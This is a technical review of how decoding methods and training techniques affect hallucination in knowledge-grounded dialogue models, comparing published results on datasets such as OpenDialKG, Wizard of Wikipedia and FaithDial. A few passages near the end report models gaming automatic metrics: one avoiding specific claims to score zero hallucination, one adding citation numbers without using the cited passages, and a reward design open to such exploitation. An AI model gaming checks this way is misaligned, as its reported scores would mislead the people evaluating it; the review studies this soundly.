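| Decoding method | Hallucinated | Faithful | Generic |
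|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 21.3% | 69.0% | 9.7% |
| Beam search | 25.7% | 68.0% | 6.3% |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.9 | 31.7% | 64.7% | 3.7% |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.5 | 33.0% | 59.9% | 7.0% |
| Top-k sampling, k = 20 | 40.3% | 55.0% | 4.7% |

The difference between any two hallucination rates has a standard error of 3.5 to 3.9 points. The rate for greedy search was lower than the rates for all three sampling methods by at least 2.9 standard errors, and the rate for beam search was lower than that for top-k sampling by 3.9 standard errors. These four differences are unlikely to be due to chance, even allowing for the ten possible comparisons. The difference between greedy search and beam search could easily be due to chance.

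The model hallucinated slightly more often with nucleus sampling at p = 0.5 than at p = 0.9. This is unexpected, because p = 0.5 discards more of the unlikely words and so should produce replies closer to those of greedy search. The difference is only about a third of a standard error, so it may well be noise.

Top-k sampling may have done worst because it keeps the same number of candidate words however likely the top word is. If the model gives the correct author's name a probability of 0.92, nucleus sampling at p = 0.9 always chooses it. Top-k sampling with k = 20 leaves up to an 8% chance of a different word. In a reply with three such names, the chance of at least one error is up to 22%.

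Greedy search has a low hallucination rate partly because it produces more vague replies. Its rate was 10.3 percentage points lower than that of nucleus sampling at p = 0.9, but its share of faithful replies was only 4.3 points higher. The other 6 points came from an increase in generic replies, such as "I don't know about that".

GPT-2 still hallucinated in about a fifth of its replies with greedy search, which involves no randomness, so randomness can't be the only cause of hallucination. In one conversation about Roald Dahl, the supplied facts listed him as the writer of *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory*. GPT-2 replied that he had also written *The Time Machine* and *The Invisible Man*, which are by H. G. Wells.

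### Did GPT-2 hallucinate more than people?

Dziri and colleagues also report that 54.8% of the human replies in OpenDialKG named something, such as a person or film, that neither the conversation nor closely related facts in the database supported. GPT-2 had a lower hallucination rate than this with all five decoding methods, so it does not appear to have amplified hallucination on this dataset.

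However, the figures measure different things. The human figure is a count of unsupported names, with earlier turns accepted as support, while the crowdworkers judged whole replies against the supplied facts. The human figure also seems to cover the entire dataset, including small talk with no facts attached, which Dziri and colleagues removed before training GPT-2.

An automatic classifier gave the opposite result, flagging 5.2% of the human replies in the test set as hallucinated and 19.0% of GPT-2's. But Dziri and colleagues had trained it with unaltered human replies as the faithful examples and human replies with replaced or swapped names as the hallucinated ones. The classifier therefore learned to treat human replies as faithful even when they were not, so its 5.2% figure is unreliable. A fair comparison would need the same people to rate both sets of replies.

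### Is the likeliest reply the faithful one?

Dziri and colleagues suggest that a model with the right facts often assigns the highest probability to the correct reply, and that sampling less likely words makes hallucination more likely. Greedy search's low hallucination rate fits this explanation. Beam search looks for more probable replies than greedy search does, and a lower p excludes more unlikely words, but neither reduced hallucination in this study. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance, so they don't refute the explanation.

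The explanation may also hold for only some datasets. In OpenDialKG, a name from the facts the worker picked is often a likely next word. In Wizard of Wikipedia, 62% of the human replies contained hallucination, much of it personal remarks that would fit almost any snippet.

A hypothetical model has learned exactly this human habit. It begins every unsupported reply with "I" and every supported one with "Surfing", so the first word determines which kind of reply follows. The table shows how often the model would hallucinate if the probability of "I" were 0.62 and if it were 0.38.

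| Decoding method | "I" has probability 0.62 | "I" has probability 0.38 |
|---|---|---|
| Full sampling | 62% | 38% |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.9 | 62% | 38% |
| Sampling at temperature 0.5 | 73% | 27% |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.6 | 100% | 0% |
| Greedy search | 100% | 0% |

When "I" has a probability of 0.62, nucleus sampling with a cutoff of 0.6 always chooses it, because that word alone reaches the cutoff. When supported replies are more likely than unsupported ones, the same preference for likely words eliminates hallucination.

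The hallucination rate also depends on how probability is spread across first words. If supported replies began with "Surfing" (0.38) and unsupported ones with "I" (0.32) or "My" (0.30), greedy search would always choose "Surfing" and never hallucinate, even though unsupported replies have 62% of the total probability. Nucleus sampling at p = 0.6 would draw from "Surfing" and "I", and would hallucinate 46% of the time.

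These calculations come from an invented model, not from measurements. The effect would be weaker in real replies, but it could still explain some of GPT-2's excess in the audit, which sampled with p = 0.6. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) describes the general idea that flaws in training data may combine with decoding to compound hallucination.

Researchers could test this by having the audit's GPT-2 answer the same conversations with greedy search, nucleus sampling and full sampling. If the effect is real, letting the model choose from more words should lower the hallucination rate, at least until very unlikely words start to cause other errors.

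### Evidence from Wizard of Wikipedia

*Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (2021) offers some evidence against a strong effect of decoding method on hallucination. The researchers trained BART, a language model, on Wizard of Wikipedia and had it retrieve its own passages from Wikipedia. They compared decoding methods using knowledge F1, which measures word overlap between a reply and the text the human wizard used.

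With one retrieval method, overlap with the source text scored 26.5 out of 100 for beam search, 24.0 for nucleus sampling at p = 0.3, 19.3 for nucleus sampling at p = 0.9, and 19.0 for top-k sampling with k = 10. Beam search also scored highest with another retrieval method and with no retrieval. Overlap with the human reply was almost the same for beam search (23.1) and nucleus sampling at p = 0.3 (23.0), so sampling seems to have reduced the use of the source text in particular.

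Beam search scored higher, whereas it should have scored lower if likely words had mostly led to small talk. But nobody rated hallucination for each decoding method, so the researchers infer it from knowledge F1, which had a correlation of −0.95 with human ratings of hallucination in a separate comparison. That comparison covered models, not decoding methods, and its raters looked for factual errors rather than unsupported content. Beam search could also raise the score by copying more of the source, as it may have done in Yang and colleagues' 2023 study of recitation.

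### Less randomness where facts matter

Several researchers have designed decoding methods to reduce hallucination without retraining the model. Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022) propose one, factual-nucleus sampling, in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*. They argue that ordinary nucleus sampling applies the same randomness at every word, which can lead the model to mix up names or make up details. Their method adjusts the randomness as the model writes.

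The first measurements covered models with 126 million to 530 billion parameters. Each model continued a sentence without being given a passage to draw on, and an automatic check counted the names that did not appear in the relevant Wikipedia article. The results for true prompts were as follows.

| Model size (parameters) | Greedy search | Nucleus sampling, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 126 million | 48.6% | 63.7% |
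| 1.3 billion | 39.9% | 52.4% |
| 530 billion | 20.9% | 33.3% |

Larger models made fewer errors, but at each size nucleus sampling had an error rate about 12 to 15 percentage points higher. Lee and colleagues reduced the largest model's error rate from 33.3% to 14.5% by combining factual-nucleus sampling with a new training method. An unknown part of that improvement came from the training. These errors concern facts recalled from memory, so they are only indirect evidence about replies based on a snippet.

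### Comparing predictions with and without the snippet

Context-aware decoding gives the snippet more influence. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, run the model twice for each word, once with the supplied text and once without it. If p₁ is a word's probability with the text and p₀ its probability without, the word's new weight is

p₁ × (p₁ / p₀)^α

and the method rescales these weights to add up to one. Setting α to zero gives ordinary decoding, and a larger α gives the text more influence. After this step, the model can still choose a word by greedy search or by sampling.

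In the surfing example, "ocean" has a probability of 0.45 with the snippet and "Pacific" has 0.25, so "ocean" is 1.8 times as likely as "Pacific". Suppose that without the snippet their probabilities would be 0.30 and 0.40. With α = 1, the weights are 0.45 × 0.45 / 0.30 = 0.675 for "ocean" and 0.25 × 0.25 / 0.40 = 0.156 for "Pacific", so "ocean" is now 4.3 times as likely.

Shi and colleagues tested context-aware decoding on news summaries, with α = 0.5 and nucleus sampling at p = 0.9. For one set of articles, it raised the score of Meta's LLaMA-30B on an automatic measure of factual consistency from 76.8 to 87.8. They also tested the model on questions about documents in which they had replaced the correct name with a random one. A faithful model should answer with the replacement. LLaMA-30B did so for 9.6% of the questions with ordinary greedy search and 37.7% with context-aware decoding.

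The improvement was much smaller for a model that already relied on its documents. The largest Flan-T5 model, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, rose from 73.0% to 77.1% on the altered documents but fell from 85.5% to 82.5% on the originals.

Shi and colleagues did not test their method on dialogue. In principle, it should favor words that depend on the snippet over small talk such as "I love it", which is about as likely without the snippet as with it. It could also make a model copy the snippet more often. Yu and colleagues' method for Chinese dialogue makes a similar comparison but leaves out the earlier conversation instead of the snippet.

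### Switching between memory and the snippet

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Factuality and Diversity Reconciled Decoding Method for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation*, try to make replies more varied without making them less accurate. Their method, DoGe, also computes each word's probability with and without the snippet, but uses the two results differently:

1. Calculate the model's confidence with the snippet and without it. The measure is √(pₘₐₓ / (H + 1)), where pₘₐₓ is the probability of the likeliest word and H is the entropy of the whole distribution in bits.
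2. If confidence without the snippet exceeds a threshold, or if adding the snippet lowers confidence, ignore the snippet for this word. Draw the word by nucleus sampling with p = 0.9.
3. Otherwise, take the four likeliest words given the snippet and score them again. The score combines the model's probability with rewards for attending to the snippet and for staying close to its meaning, and subtracts a penalty for repetition. Choose the word with the highest score.

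For the six words in the surfing example, H is 2.09 bits and confidence is 0.38. If the model gave one word a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, confidence would be 0.78.

A model can be confident in a word that the snippet does not support. After "I absolutely love to", it may be very confident about "surf" even without the snippet, so DoGe would let it finish the unsupported remark. Yang and colleagues accept content from outside the snippet if it is true, but such content would be hallucination under the audit's definition. In Yang and colleagues' example about Michael Jordan, nucleus sampling gets facts about his career wrong, beam search copies the snippet, and DoGe adds information that the snippet lacks.

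Yang and colleagues compared decoding methods on Llama 2 models, using three example replies in the prompt and no further training on the datasets. In the table, "faithful" is the share of replies that the FaithDial critic judged faithful, and "variety" is the percentage of two-word sequences that are distinct. The results are for the 7-billion-parameter model on Wizard of Wikipedia conversations about familiar topics.

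| Decoding method | Wizard of Wikipedia, faithful | Wizard of Wikipedia, variety | FaithDial, faithful | FaithDial, variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 31.5% | 40.3 | 36.5% | 39.0 |
| Beam search, 3 candidates | 42.8% | 41.9 | 46.2% | 40.0 |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.9 | 25.3% | 44.6 | 29.2% | 43.5 |
| Factual-nucleus sampling | 26.4% | 43.1 | 31.3% | 42.3 |
| DoGe | 43.9% | 49.6 | 48.0% | 47.5 |

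Nucleus sampling again did worse than greedy search, and factual-nucleus sampling recovered only one or two of the lost points. Beam search did much better than greedy search here, although it had no advantage on OpenDialKG and larger beams increased hallucination in translation. Beam search's higher scores may partly reflect copying, which tends to score well on automatic measures of faithfulness.

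DoGe improves on beam search mainly in variety. Beam search scored higher on faithfulness for unfamiliar Wizard of Wikipedia topics (43.7% against 43.2%) and for Holl-E, a set of conversations about films (39.9% against 37.4%). When Yang and colleagues removed the option to ignore the snippet, DoGe's faithfulness on Wizard of Wikipedia barely changed, but its variety fell from 49.6 to 45.4. Removing the extra scores in the third step lowered faithfulness to 31.0%, close to greedy search's score.

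The critic's absolute rates are doubtful, given its errors on T5's replies. They also differ greatly from the results of a second test, in which GPT-4 judged whether 200 replies from each method agreed with world knowledge. On Wizard of Wikipedia, GPT-4 accepted 87.0% of the greedy replies, while the critic judged only 31.5% faithful. Many replies were apparently true or harmless but unsupported. DoGe and beam search both scored 87.5% with GPT-4 and nucleus sampling scored 81.5%, but with 200 replies per method, that gap could be due to chance.

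### The cost in variety

When Yang and colleagues varied the temperature and p on Wizard of Wikipedia, the settings that gave more varied replies also gave less faithful ones. A designer who wants a lively conversation might therefore accept some extra hallucination. The trade-off does not always hold, since beam search scored higher than greedy search for both faithfulness and variety.

Some measures exaggerate how much diversity greedy search loses. Lee and colleagues had each model continue every prompt ten times and measured the share of four-word sequences that were distinct. Their largest model scored 0.90 with nucleus sampling and 0.08 with greedy search. But greedy search produces the same continuation every time, and ten identical texts can't score above 0.1, however varied each one is.

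Repetition within a text is a more serious problem. About 16% of the largest model's greedy continuations ended in repeated phrases, compared with 0.1% for nucleus sampling. For the smallest model, the figures were 59% and 0.6%. In one example, the largest model repeated a sentence about lung cancer diagnoses until it reached its length limit. Short dialogue replies are less prone to such loops.

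Greedy decoding hallucinated the least on OpenDialKG, but it may not have produced the best conversation. Crowdworkers rated 95.7% of greedy replies as fluent, compared with 99.1% for nucleus sampling at p = 0.9. They also judged that 81.7% of greedy replies made sense in the conversation, compared with 87.7% for nucleus sampling at p = 0.5, a difference of about two standard errors.

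## Which changes to training reduce unsupported content, and at what cost?

Rewriting the training replies has reduced hallucination the most, and it also improved the conversation. Methods that keep the original replies but steer the model away from unsupported ones also help, although some make the model copy its knowledge snippet. Dziri and colleagues trained T5 on clean data and found that none of the extra methods they tried made a clear further difference. Methods aimed at exposure bias usually also change the training objective, so it is hard to tell whether reducing exposure bias caused their results.

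### Labelling the training replies

Control tokens are labels that tell a model what kind of reply to write. Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues (2021), in *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features*, labelled each gold reply in Wizard of Wikipedia in three ways:

- Objective voice: whether the reply contains a first-person singular pronoun, such as "I".
- Lexical precision: whether the share of its words that appear in the snippet is high, medium or low, with a third of the replies in each group.
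- Entailment: whether an automatic classifier judges that the reply follows from the snippet.

"I absolutely love to surf" would get the first-person label and, if the classifier is right, the non-entailed one. The model receives the labels, c, as part of its input, and the loss is otherwise unchanged:

L = −∑ₜ log p(gₜ | x, c, g₁ … gₜ₋₁)

The model still trains on every human reply, but it can learn to associate small talk and faithful replies with different labels. At test time there is no gold reply to label, so the researchers always supply the labels for an impersonal, high-precision, entailed reply.

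Rashkin and colleagues tested each label separately. The table shows the results for T5, with the human training replies for comparison.

| Source of replies | No first person | Words found in snippet | Judged entailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human wizards (training replies) | 56% | 43% | 23% |
| T5, no labels | 49.8% | 63.9% | 44.4% |
| T5, objective voice only | 99.4% | 70.7% | 65.1% |
| T5, lexical precision only | 63.3% | 76.1% | 60.7% |
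| T5, entailment only | 80.3% | 77.7% | 80.0% |
| T5, all three | 99.9% | 84.2% | 89.4% |

The objective-voice label depends only on pronouns, yet it raised the share of entailed replies by about 21 points. This suggests that much of T5's unsupported content was probably first-person statements learned from the wizards. Training with the labels still uses teacher forcing and gold prefixes, so the labels can't have worked by removing exposure bias.

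T5 without labels used the first person slightly more often than the wizards, but the classifier marked its replies as entailed almost twice as often as theirs. GPT-2 without labels also scored higher than the wizards, at 34.9%, although the audit's linguists found that fewer of GPT-2's replies were supported than people's. Automatic classifiers tend to give copied wording higher scores, which may explain why the two results conflict.

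Human raters confirmed that the labels helped. Three people scored each of 100 replies per model from 1 to 5.

| T5 version | Relevance | Faithfulness | Objectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | 4.84 | 3.66 | 2.82 |
| Control tokens | 4.66 | 4.64 | 4.53 |
| Resampling | 4.77 | 4.14 | 3.82 |
| Both | 4.82 | 4.42 | 4.30 |

Resampling, which draws up to ten replies until one passes all three automatic checks, improved faithfulness without any change to training. Ordinary T5 can therefore often write a supported reply even when its first attempt is unsupported.

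The labels do not help a model that fails to connect the snippet with the question. In one conversation, someone asks whether George Foreman invented the grill he promotes, and the snippet names Michael Boehm as the creator of the concept. With and without the labels, GPT-2 generated answers that credited Foreman with the invention while also naming Boehm.

### Faithful but unhelpful

The loss of relevance looks small in those ratings, but the 2022 audit found a much larger drawback. Its CTRL model was GPT-2 with control tokens, so comparing it with plain GPT-2 shows what kind of replies replaced the hallucinated ones.

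| Dataset | Model | Hallucinated | Supported but uncooperative | Supported and cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | GPT-2 | 81.2% | 3.6% | 11.7% |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | CTRL | 36.0% | 42.0% | 19.5% |
| CMU-DoG | GPT-2 | 81.5% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| CMU-DoG | CTRL | 67.0% | 17.0% | 13.5% |
| TopicalChat | GPT-2 | 79.0% | 5.0% | 6.5% |
| TopicalChat | CTRL | 65.2% | 20.7% | 12.1% |

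(The remaining replies were generic.)

With CTRL, hallucination on Wizard of Wikipedia fell by 45.2 points, but the share of replies that were both supported and cooperative rose by only 7.8 points. Most of the improvement came from replies that kept to the snippet and ignored the conversation. Human wizards gave supported and cooperative replies 24.1% of the time, more often than CTRL, even though CTRL hallucinated much less.

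In an example from Rashkin and colleagues, one speaker says that even riding a bike is hard because of a poor sense of balance. GPT-2 with control tokens replies that people have also used unicycles in activities similar to mountain biking. This repeats nearly the whole snippet and doesn't respond to the remark.

Dziri and colleagues later compared control tokens with other methods in their FaithDial paper, using T5 and human raters. The raters first judged whether each reply was faithful, then scored the faithful ones from 1 to 4 for cooperativeness, engagingness and use of the model's own wording.

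| Training data | Method | Hallucinated | Cooperative | Own wording | Engaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | Ordinary training | 55.8% | 2.97 | 1.95 | 1.72 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | Control tokens | 44.2% | 1.97 | 0.92 | 1.33 |
| FaithDial | Ordinary training | 23.2% | 3.63 | 2.43 | 2.33 |
| FaithDial | Control tokens | 20.8% | 2.55 | 1.42 | 2.10 |
| FaithDial | Contrastive training | 19.9% | 3.79 | 2.92 | 2.60 |

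(The 0.92 must be an error or come from a different scale, since the lowest possible score was 1.)

With 200 replies per version, the drop in hallucination from 55.8% to 44.2% is about 2.3 standard errors, so control tokens probably did reduce hallucination on the noisy data, but faithful replies became much less cooperative. Loss truncation reduced hallucination by a similar amount, to 42.5%, and its cooperativeness score was 2.87, almost the same as with ordinary training. The loss of cooperativeness therefore seems to come from control tokens in particular, probably from the label for high overlap with the snippet.

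On the clean data, control tokens lowered hallucination by only 2.4 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance, but cooperativeness still fell by more than a point. Like loss truncation, control tokens seem to reduce the hallucination inherited from the training data but not the hallucination T5 adds.

### Contrasting good and bad replies

The likelihood loss barely penalises a model for giving some probability to unsupported replies that no person wrote. Contrastive training adds a penalty by showing the model explicit examples of what not to write. Dziri and colleagues used a loss called InfoNCE alongside the ordinary one:

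L = −log [exp(c · r⁺) / ∑ᵣ exp(c · r)]

Here c and r⁺ are vectors for the context (the conversation and snippet) and the faithful reply, and the sum covers r⁺ and the vectors for the unfaithful replies. The dot product is larger when two vectors point in similar directions, so the loss is low when c matches r⁺ better than it matches the unfaithful replies.

Suppose there are two unfaithful replies. If the faithful reply has a dot product of 2 with the context and each unfaithful reply has 1, the loss is about 0.55. If training changes these values to 3 and 0, the loss falls to about 0.09.

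Some of the unfaithful examples were original wizard replies that annotators had labelled as hallucinated. For the others, the researchers changed a verb or a name in the snippet and had a model trained on Wizard of Wikipedia reply to the altered version, which produced a reply that did not fit the real snippet. Each faithful reply had up to eight unfaithful counterparts.

This experiment comes close to isolating the effect of the training objective, because contrastive training added a penalty for unfaithful replies while the training data and gold prefixes stayed the same. If the lack of that penalty were the main source of T5's added hallucination, contrastive training should have removed much of it. The hallucination rate fell from 23.2% to 19.9%, which is still 14.3 points above the 5.6% in the training replies. The 95% interval for the change runs from a rise of about 5 points to a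 fall of about 11, so a moderate benefit is possible.

Dziri and colleagues report that contrastive training has a statistically significant advantage even over control tokens on the same data. The difference is 0.9 points, or about two replies in 200, which is too small to support that claim.

The result also does not decisively test the likelihood explanation. InfoNCE changes how well the model's internal representations separate good replies from bad ones, but a model could learn this separation without always using it when it picks words.

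The faithful replies from contrastive training scored higher on all three qualities than those from ordinary training and borrowed less of the snippet's wording, so contrastive training did not make the replies less useful. The contrastively trained T5 responded appropriately to 83.2% of 200 questions that the snippet could not answer, compared with 33.3% for the T5 trained on Wizard of Wikipedia with loss truncation. Most of that gap could come from FaithDial's examples of admitting ignorance.

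### Subtracting a hallucinating model

Researchers can also edit a trained model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *Task arithmetic*, as this approach is known, treats the change that training makes to those numbers as something that can be added or subtracted:

1. Train a dialogue model on all the data. Call its parameters θ₀.
2. Train a copy further on hallucinated replies only. Call the result, known as the anti-expert, θₐ.
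3. Subtract a fraction λ of the difference from the original model, giving θ₀ − λ(θₐ − θ₀).

*Elastic Weight Removal for Faithful and Abstractive Dialogue Generation* (2023) proposes a refinement, on the grounds that some parameters probably contribute more to hallucination than others. It estimates each parameter's importance with the Fisher information, calculated as the average squared slope of the log-probability with respect to that parameter. If f₀ is a parameter's importance to the original model and f₁ its importance to the anti-expert's change, the new value is

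θ′ = θ₀ − wθₐ, where w = λ₁f₁ / (λ₀f₀ + λ₁f₁)

The constants λ₀ and λ₁ set the overall strength. Parameters that matter mainly for hallucination have a large w, while those that matter mainly for ordinary dialogue have a small w and hardly change.

This formula also differs from simple subtraction because it subtracts part of the anti-expert's whole value, not just part of its difference from the original model. This shrinks the parameters that the method links to hallucination towards zero. For example, if a parameter is 2.0 in the original model and 2.2 in the anti-expert, subtracting a tenth of the difference gives 1.98, while elastic weight removal with w = 0.1 gives 1.78.

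For Wizard of Wikipedia, the hallucinated replies came from FaithDial's annotations. Other datasets lack such labels, so the researchers paired ordinary replies with randomly chosen snippets, which worked about as well. A model trained on those pairs learns to write replies that its snippet doesn't support, whatever their content. This suggests that the subtraction helps mainly by removing a general tendency to ignore the snippet, rather than the wizards' particular kinds of small talk.

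The table shows automatic results for the smaller of two Flan-T5 models on Wizard of Wikipedia conversations about familiar topics. Q² generates questions about a reply and looks for the answers in the snippet. The copying score rises with the squared length of the passages a reply copies from the snippet.

| Method | Unfaithful, by critic | Q² | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 24.3% | 76.2 | 12.4 |
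| Task arithmetic | 19.4% | 75.9 | 11.1 |
| Elastic weight removal | 18.1% | 78.0 | 13.5 |
| Control tokens | 10.3% | 83.9 | 13.9 |
| Control tokens and elastic weight removal | 5.7% | 86.8 | 16.3 |

Elastic weight removal helped, but less than control tokens. Combining the two gave the best faithfulness scores but also the most copying. The FaithDial critic may overstate the method's benefit, because it was trained to detect hallucination on the same annotations that supplied the anti-expert's training replies. Expert annotators, whose judgments are better evidence, also found that the method made replies more attributable to the source.

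To reduce the copying, the researchers trained another model on replies that used many of the snippet's words but only in short runs, and added its parameter change instead of subtracting it. Adjusting the strength of this addition let them trade some faithfulness for more paraphrasing, and some settings beat the ordinary model on both.

### Replacing gold words in training

All of these methods train the dialogue model on existing text. Scheduled sampling, which Samy Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2015, addresses exposure bias directly by gradually replacing gold words in the model's input with the model's own predictions. After each replacement, the model is still trained to predict the next gold word.

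That last detail is a problem because the gold word may no longer fit the prefix. Suppose half of the human replies to a message are "ocean waves" and half are "tidal bores". If the model picks the first word itself, its choice is independent of the person's reply, so after "ocean" the gold second word is "waves" half the time and "bores" half the time. The model that minimises this loss gives the two words equal probability whatever came first, so half of its replies are "ocean bores" or "tidal waves", which nobody wrote.

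Scheduled sampling does less damage when it replaces a smaller share of words. If it replaces 20% of the first words, the best prediction after "ocean" gives "bores" a probability of 10%, while a perfect learner trained on gold prefixes would give it zero. Scheduled sampling can therefore teach a model to combine halves of two supported statements into an unsupported one. Minimum risk training avoids this mismatch because it scores whole replies that the model generated.

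### Rewarding faithful replies

Reinforcement learning also trains on whole replies the model generates. A reward function scores each reply, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. If the reward measures how well the snippet supports the reply, this changes both the prefixes and the objective, as minimum risk training does. A drop in unsupported content would therefore not show whether the original prefixes or the original objective had caused the problem.

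One comparison in the elastic weight removal study comes closer to separating them. It is between control tokens and Quark, a method that samples replies from the model after each pass through the data, labels them by quality, and trains the model on the labelled samples. The study used the same entailment and overlap labels for both methods. Both train the model to predict the next word of a labelled reply, but Quark uses replies written by the model instead of by people.

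The table compares the two on Wizard of Wikipedia and on DSTC9, a set of task-oriented conversations in which some replies depend on short FAQ documents.

| Dataset | Model size | Method | Unfaithful, by critic | Q² | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | Base | Control tokens | 10.3% | 83.9 | 13.9 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | Base | Quark | 7.9% | 91.9 | 18.6 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | Large | Control tokens | 11.3% | 82.0 | 13.4 |
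| Wizard of Wikipedia | Large | Quark | 9.1% | 91.4 | 16.9 |
| DSTC9 | Base | Control tokens | 5.3% | 79.8 | 3.3 |
| DSTC9 | Base | Quark | 5.7% | 73.1 | 2.0 |
| DSTC9 | Large | Control tokens | 6.8% | 77.4 | 2.7 |
| DSTC9 | Large | Quark | 6.0% | 74.7 | 3.1 |

Training on the model's own replies with Quark improved both Q² and the critic's results for faithfulness on Wizard of Wikipedia, but on DSTC9 Q² was lower and the critic's results were mixed. If exposure bias were a large and general cause of hallucination, Quark should have done better on both datasets. Its advantage on Wizard of Wikipedia also came with more copying, which tends to raise automatic scores.

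The comparison still changes more than the prefixes. A model that trains on its own samples no longer directly imitates the wizards' small talk, so the words it learns to predict change too. Quark also trained for 5 passes instead of 10.

Pandya tested a more common form of reinforcement learning, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in the 2026 study of citations in English and Hindi. For each prompt, the model writes four replies, and each reply's reward R becomes an advantage relative to the others:

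A = (R − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. If four replies get rewards of 2, 0, 0 and −2, their advantages are about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. If all four get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

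GRPO changed the hallucination rate by no more than 0.1 points in any of the six models. This is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general, because the models' overall rates on an automatic test were already between 0% and 1.4% after ordinary training. Pandya suggests that there was little left to reward, and that the penalty may have been too strong and the run, at 500 steps, too short. In five of the six models, the average reward had fallen from its peak by the end of the run.

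A badly chosen reward could make hallucination worse. Pandya's reward adds 5 points for a correct citation and subtracts 10 for what it calls hallucination, but the deduction applies only when the model cites a passage number that doesn't exist. Another term rewards factual consistency, which should discourage false claims. If that term misses an unsupported claim, the model could still gain by attaching a valid passage number to it, while admitting ignorance without a citation would earn no citation bonus. The changes in Pandya's results are tiny and show no sign that this happened.

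### Learning from a teacher's corrections

On-policy distillation replaces the single reward with a score at every word. A small model, the student, writes a reply, and a stronger teacher model supplies its own probabilities for each next word after the student's prefix. Let p be the student's probabilities and q the teacher's. The ordinary loss and the on-policy objective are

L = −∑ₜ log p(gₜ | x, g₁ … gₜ₋₁)

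J = E[∑ₜ KL(p(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ‖ q(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁))], where the student wrote y

The first formula uses gold words as both the prefix and the target. Training minimises the second formula, which uses the student's own words as the prefix and compares its predictions with the teacher's probabilities. The student therefore trains on the kind of prefix it will have at test time. The teacher's probabilities also fit that prefix, whereas the gold words used as targets in scheduled sampling may not.

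The second formula also reverses the direction of the divergence. Suppose that, after some prefix, the teacher assigns "ocean" a probability of 0.99 and "Pacific" 0.01, while the student assigns them 0.8 and 0.2. The forward divergence, KL(q ‖ p), is 0.18 nats, and the reverse divergence in J is 0.43 nats. Reverse divergence penalizes the student more for giving probability to words to which the teacher assigns low probability, so it could reduce hallucination even if the prefixes made no difference.

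Two studies from 2026 show that the approach works for other purposes. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher useful text that the student could not see, such as an optimised system prompt, and trained the student to behave as though it had the text too. Their method was more accurate than the baselines in mathematics, text-based games and specialised tasks. A designer could in principle use it with a prompt that tells the teacher to keep to the snippet, but Ye and colleagues measured task accuracy, not whether replies stayed within a supplied passage.

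The other study concerns a weakness of the method. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Backtracking When It Strays*, argue that a teacher gives poorer guidance when it has to continue a student's flawed text, because such text is unlike anything it would write. They call this reversed exposure bias. Using Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-120b as teachers for a 4-billion-parameter student, they report two patterns:

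- On text that the student wrote, the student gave its own words a higher probability than the teacher did.
- The teacher's predictions after student-written text differed from its predictions after its own text, and the difference grew as the text got longer.

The first pattern is weak evidence. Let p be the student's probability and q the teacher's. For text sampled from the student's full distribution, the average of log p − log q is the divergence KL(p ‖ q), which cannot be negative. On average, any student therefore assigns its own words a higher log probability than a teacher with a different distribution does, even if the teacher is always right. The student also needs to learn from the low probabilities the teacher assigns to bad words. The second pattern fits the theory better, but even a perfect teacher should make different predictions given two texts that make different points.

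In Wang and colleagues' method, the student model generates text until the teacher model assigns too low a probability to a step. The method then returns to the point where the teacher's probability fell most sharply, and the teacher continues from there. The student trains on its own text followed by a transition and the teacher's correction. The method allows more deviation where the teacher is uncertain, since several continuations may then be reasonable. It improved results on reasoning tasks by about 3% on average, which suggests that correcting the prefix is useful, at least in long chains of reasoning.

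A dialogue reply is much shorter, so the teacher sees a smaller amount of flawed text. But a teacher can go wrong after only three words. If the student has written "I absolutely love", a good teacher, like a person, may well predict "surfing" next. Training would then penalise the student for the unsupported opening but teach it to finish the claim. Going back to before the opening would avoid this. Adding a correction afterwards could also work, but the other speaker would have to read the mistake first, which doesn't happen when the mistake is in hidden reasoning.

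### Avoiding errors by saying little

A model can lower its hallucination rate by making fewer claims, as happened when greedy decoding produced more generic replies. Pandya reports a possible case in LLaMA-3.2-1B. After the model was trained on English dialogues with citations, its automatically measured hallucination rate in English fell from 81.0% to 0%, but it never cited a passage. Pandya concludes that the model had learned to write generic text and avoid specific claims.

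The study's example does not fit that explanation well, because the model made a specific claim and then rambled rather than refusing to commit. Asked about bringing alcohol to a restaurant, it answered clearly that customers could not bring their own to a named Pizza Hut, which agrees with the reference answer. It then asked a string of questions about reservations.

The automatic measures also give conflicting results. After this training, LLaMA and Gemma-2-2B both had a hallucination rate of 0% in English, but on a separate test of factual consistency, scored from 0 to 1, they reached only 0.29 and 0.10. Human raters would have to read LLaMA's replies to determine whether they were faithful, evasive or neither.

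A model can cite a passage without using it. Pandya tested for this by removing the cited passage from the input and checking whether the citation disappeared. After the full training, 88.9% of citations disappeared for the smallest Flan-T5 model. None did for Mistral-7B, so it had apparently learned to add passage numbers without relying on the passages.

The largest Flan-T5 model went further than LLaMA and, after the English citation training, returned an empty reply to every test prompt. Yet its loss on gold text was 1.64, lower than the 1.78 and 1.92 of the two smaller versions, which worked normally. Exposure bias can't explain this failure, because the model ended its reply at the first position, where there are no earlier reply words to differ between training and testing. The loss is averaged over every word of the gold reply, so a serious error at that one position can barely raise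 it. The model began writing replies again after the next stage of training, which added Hindi dialogues.
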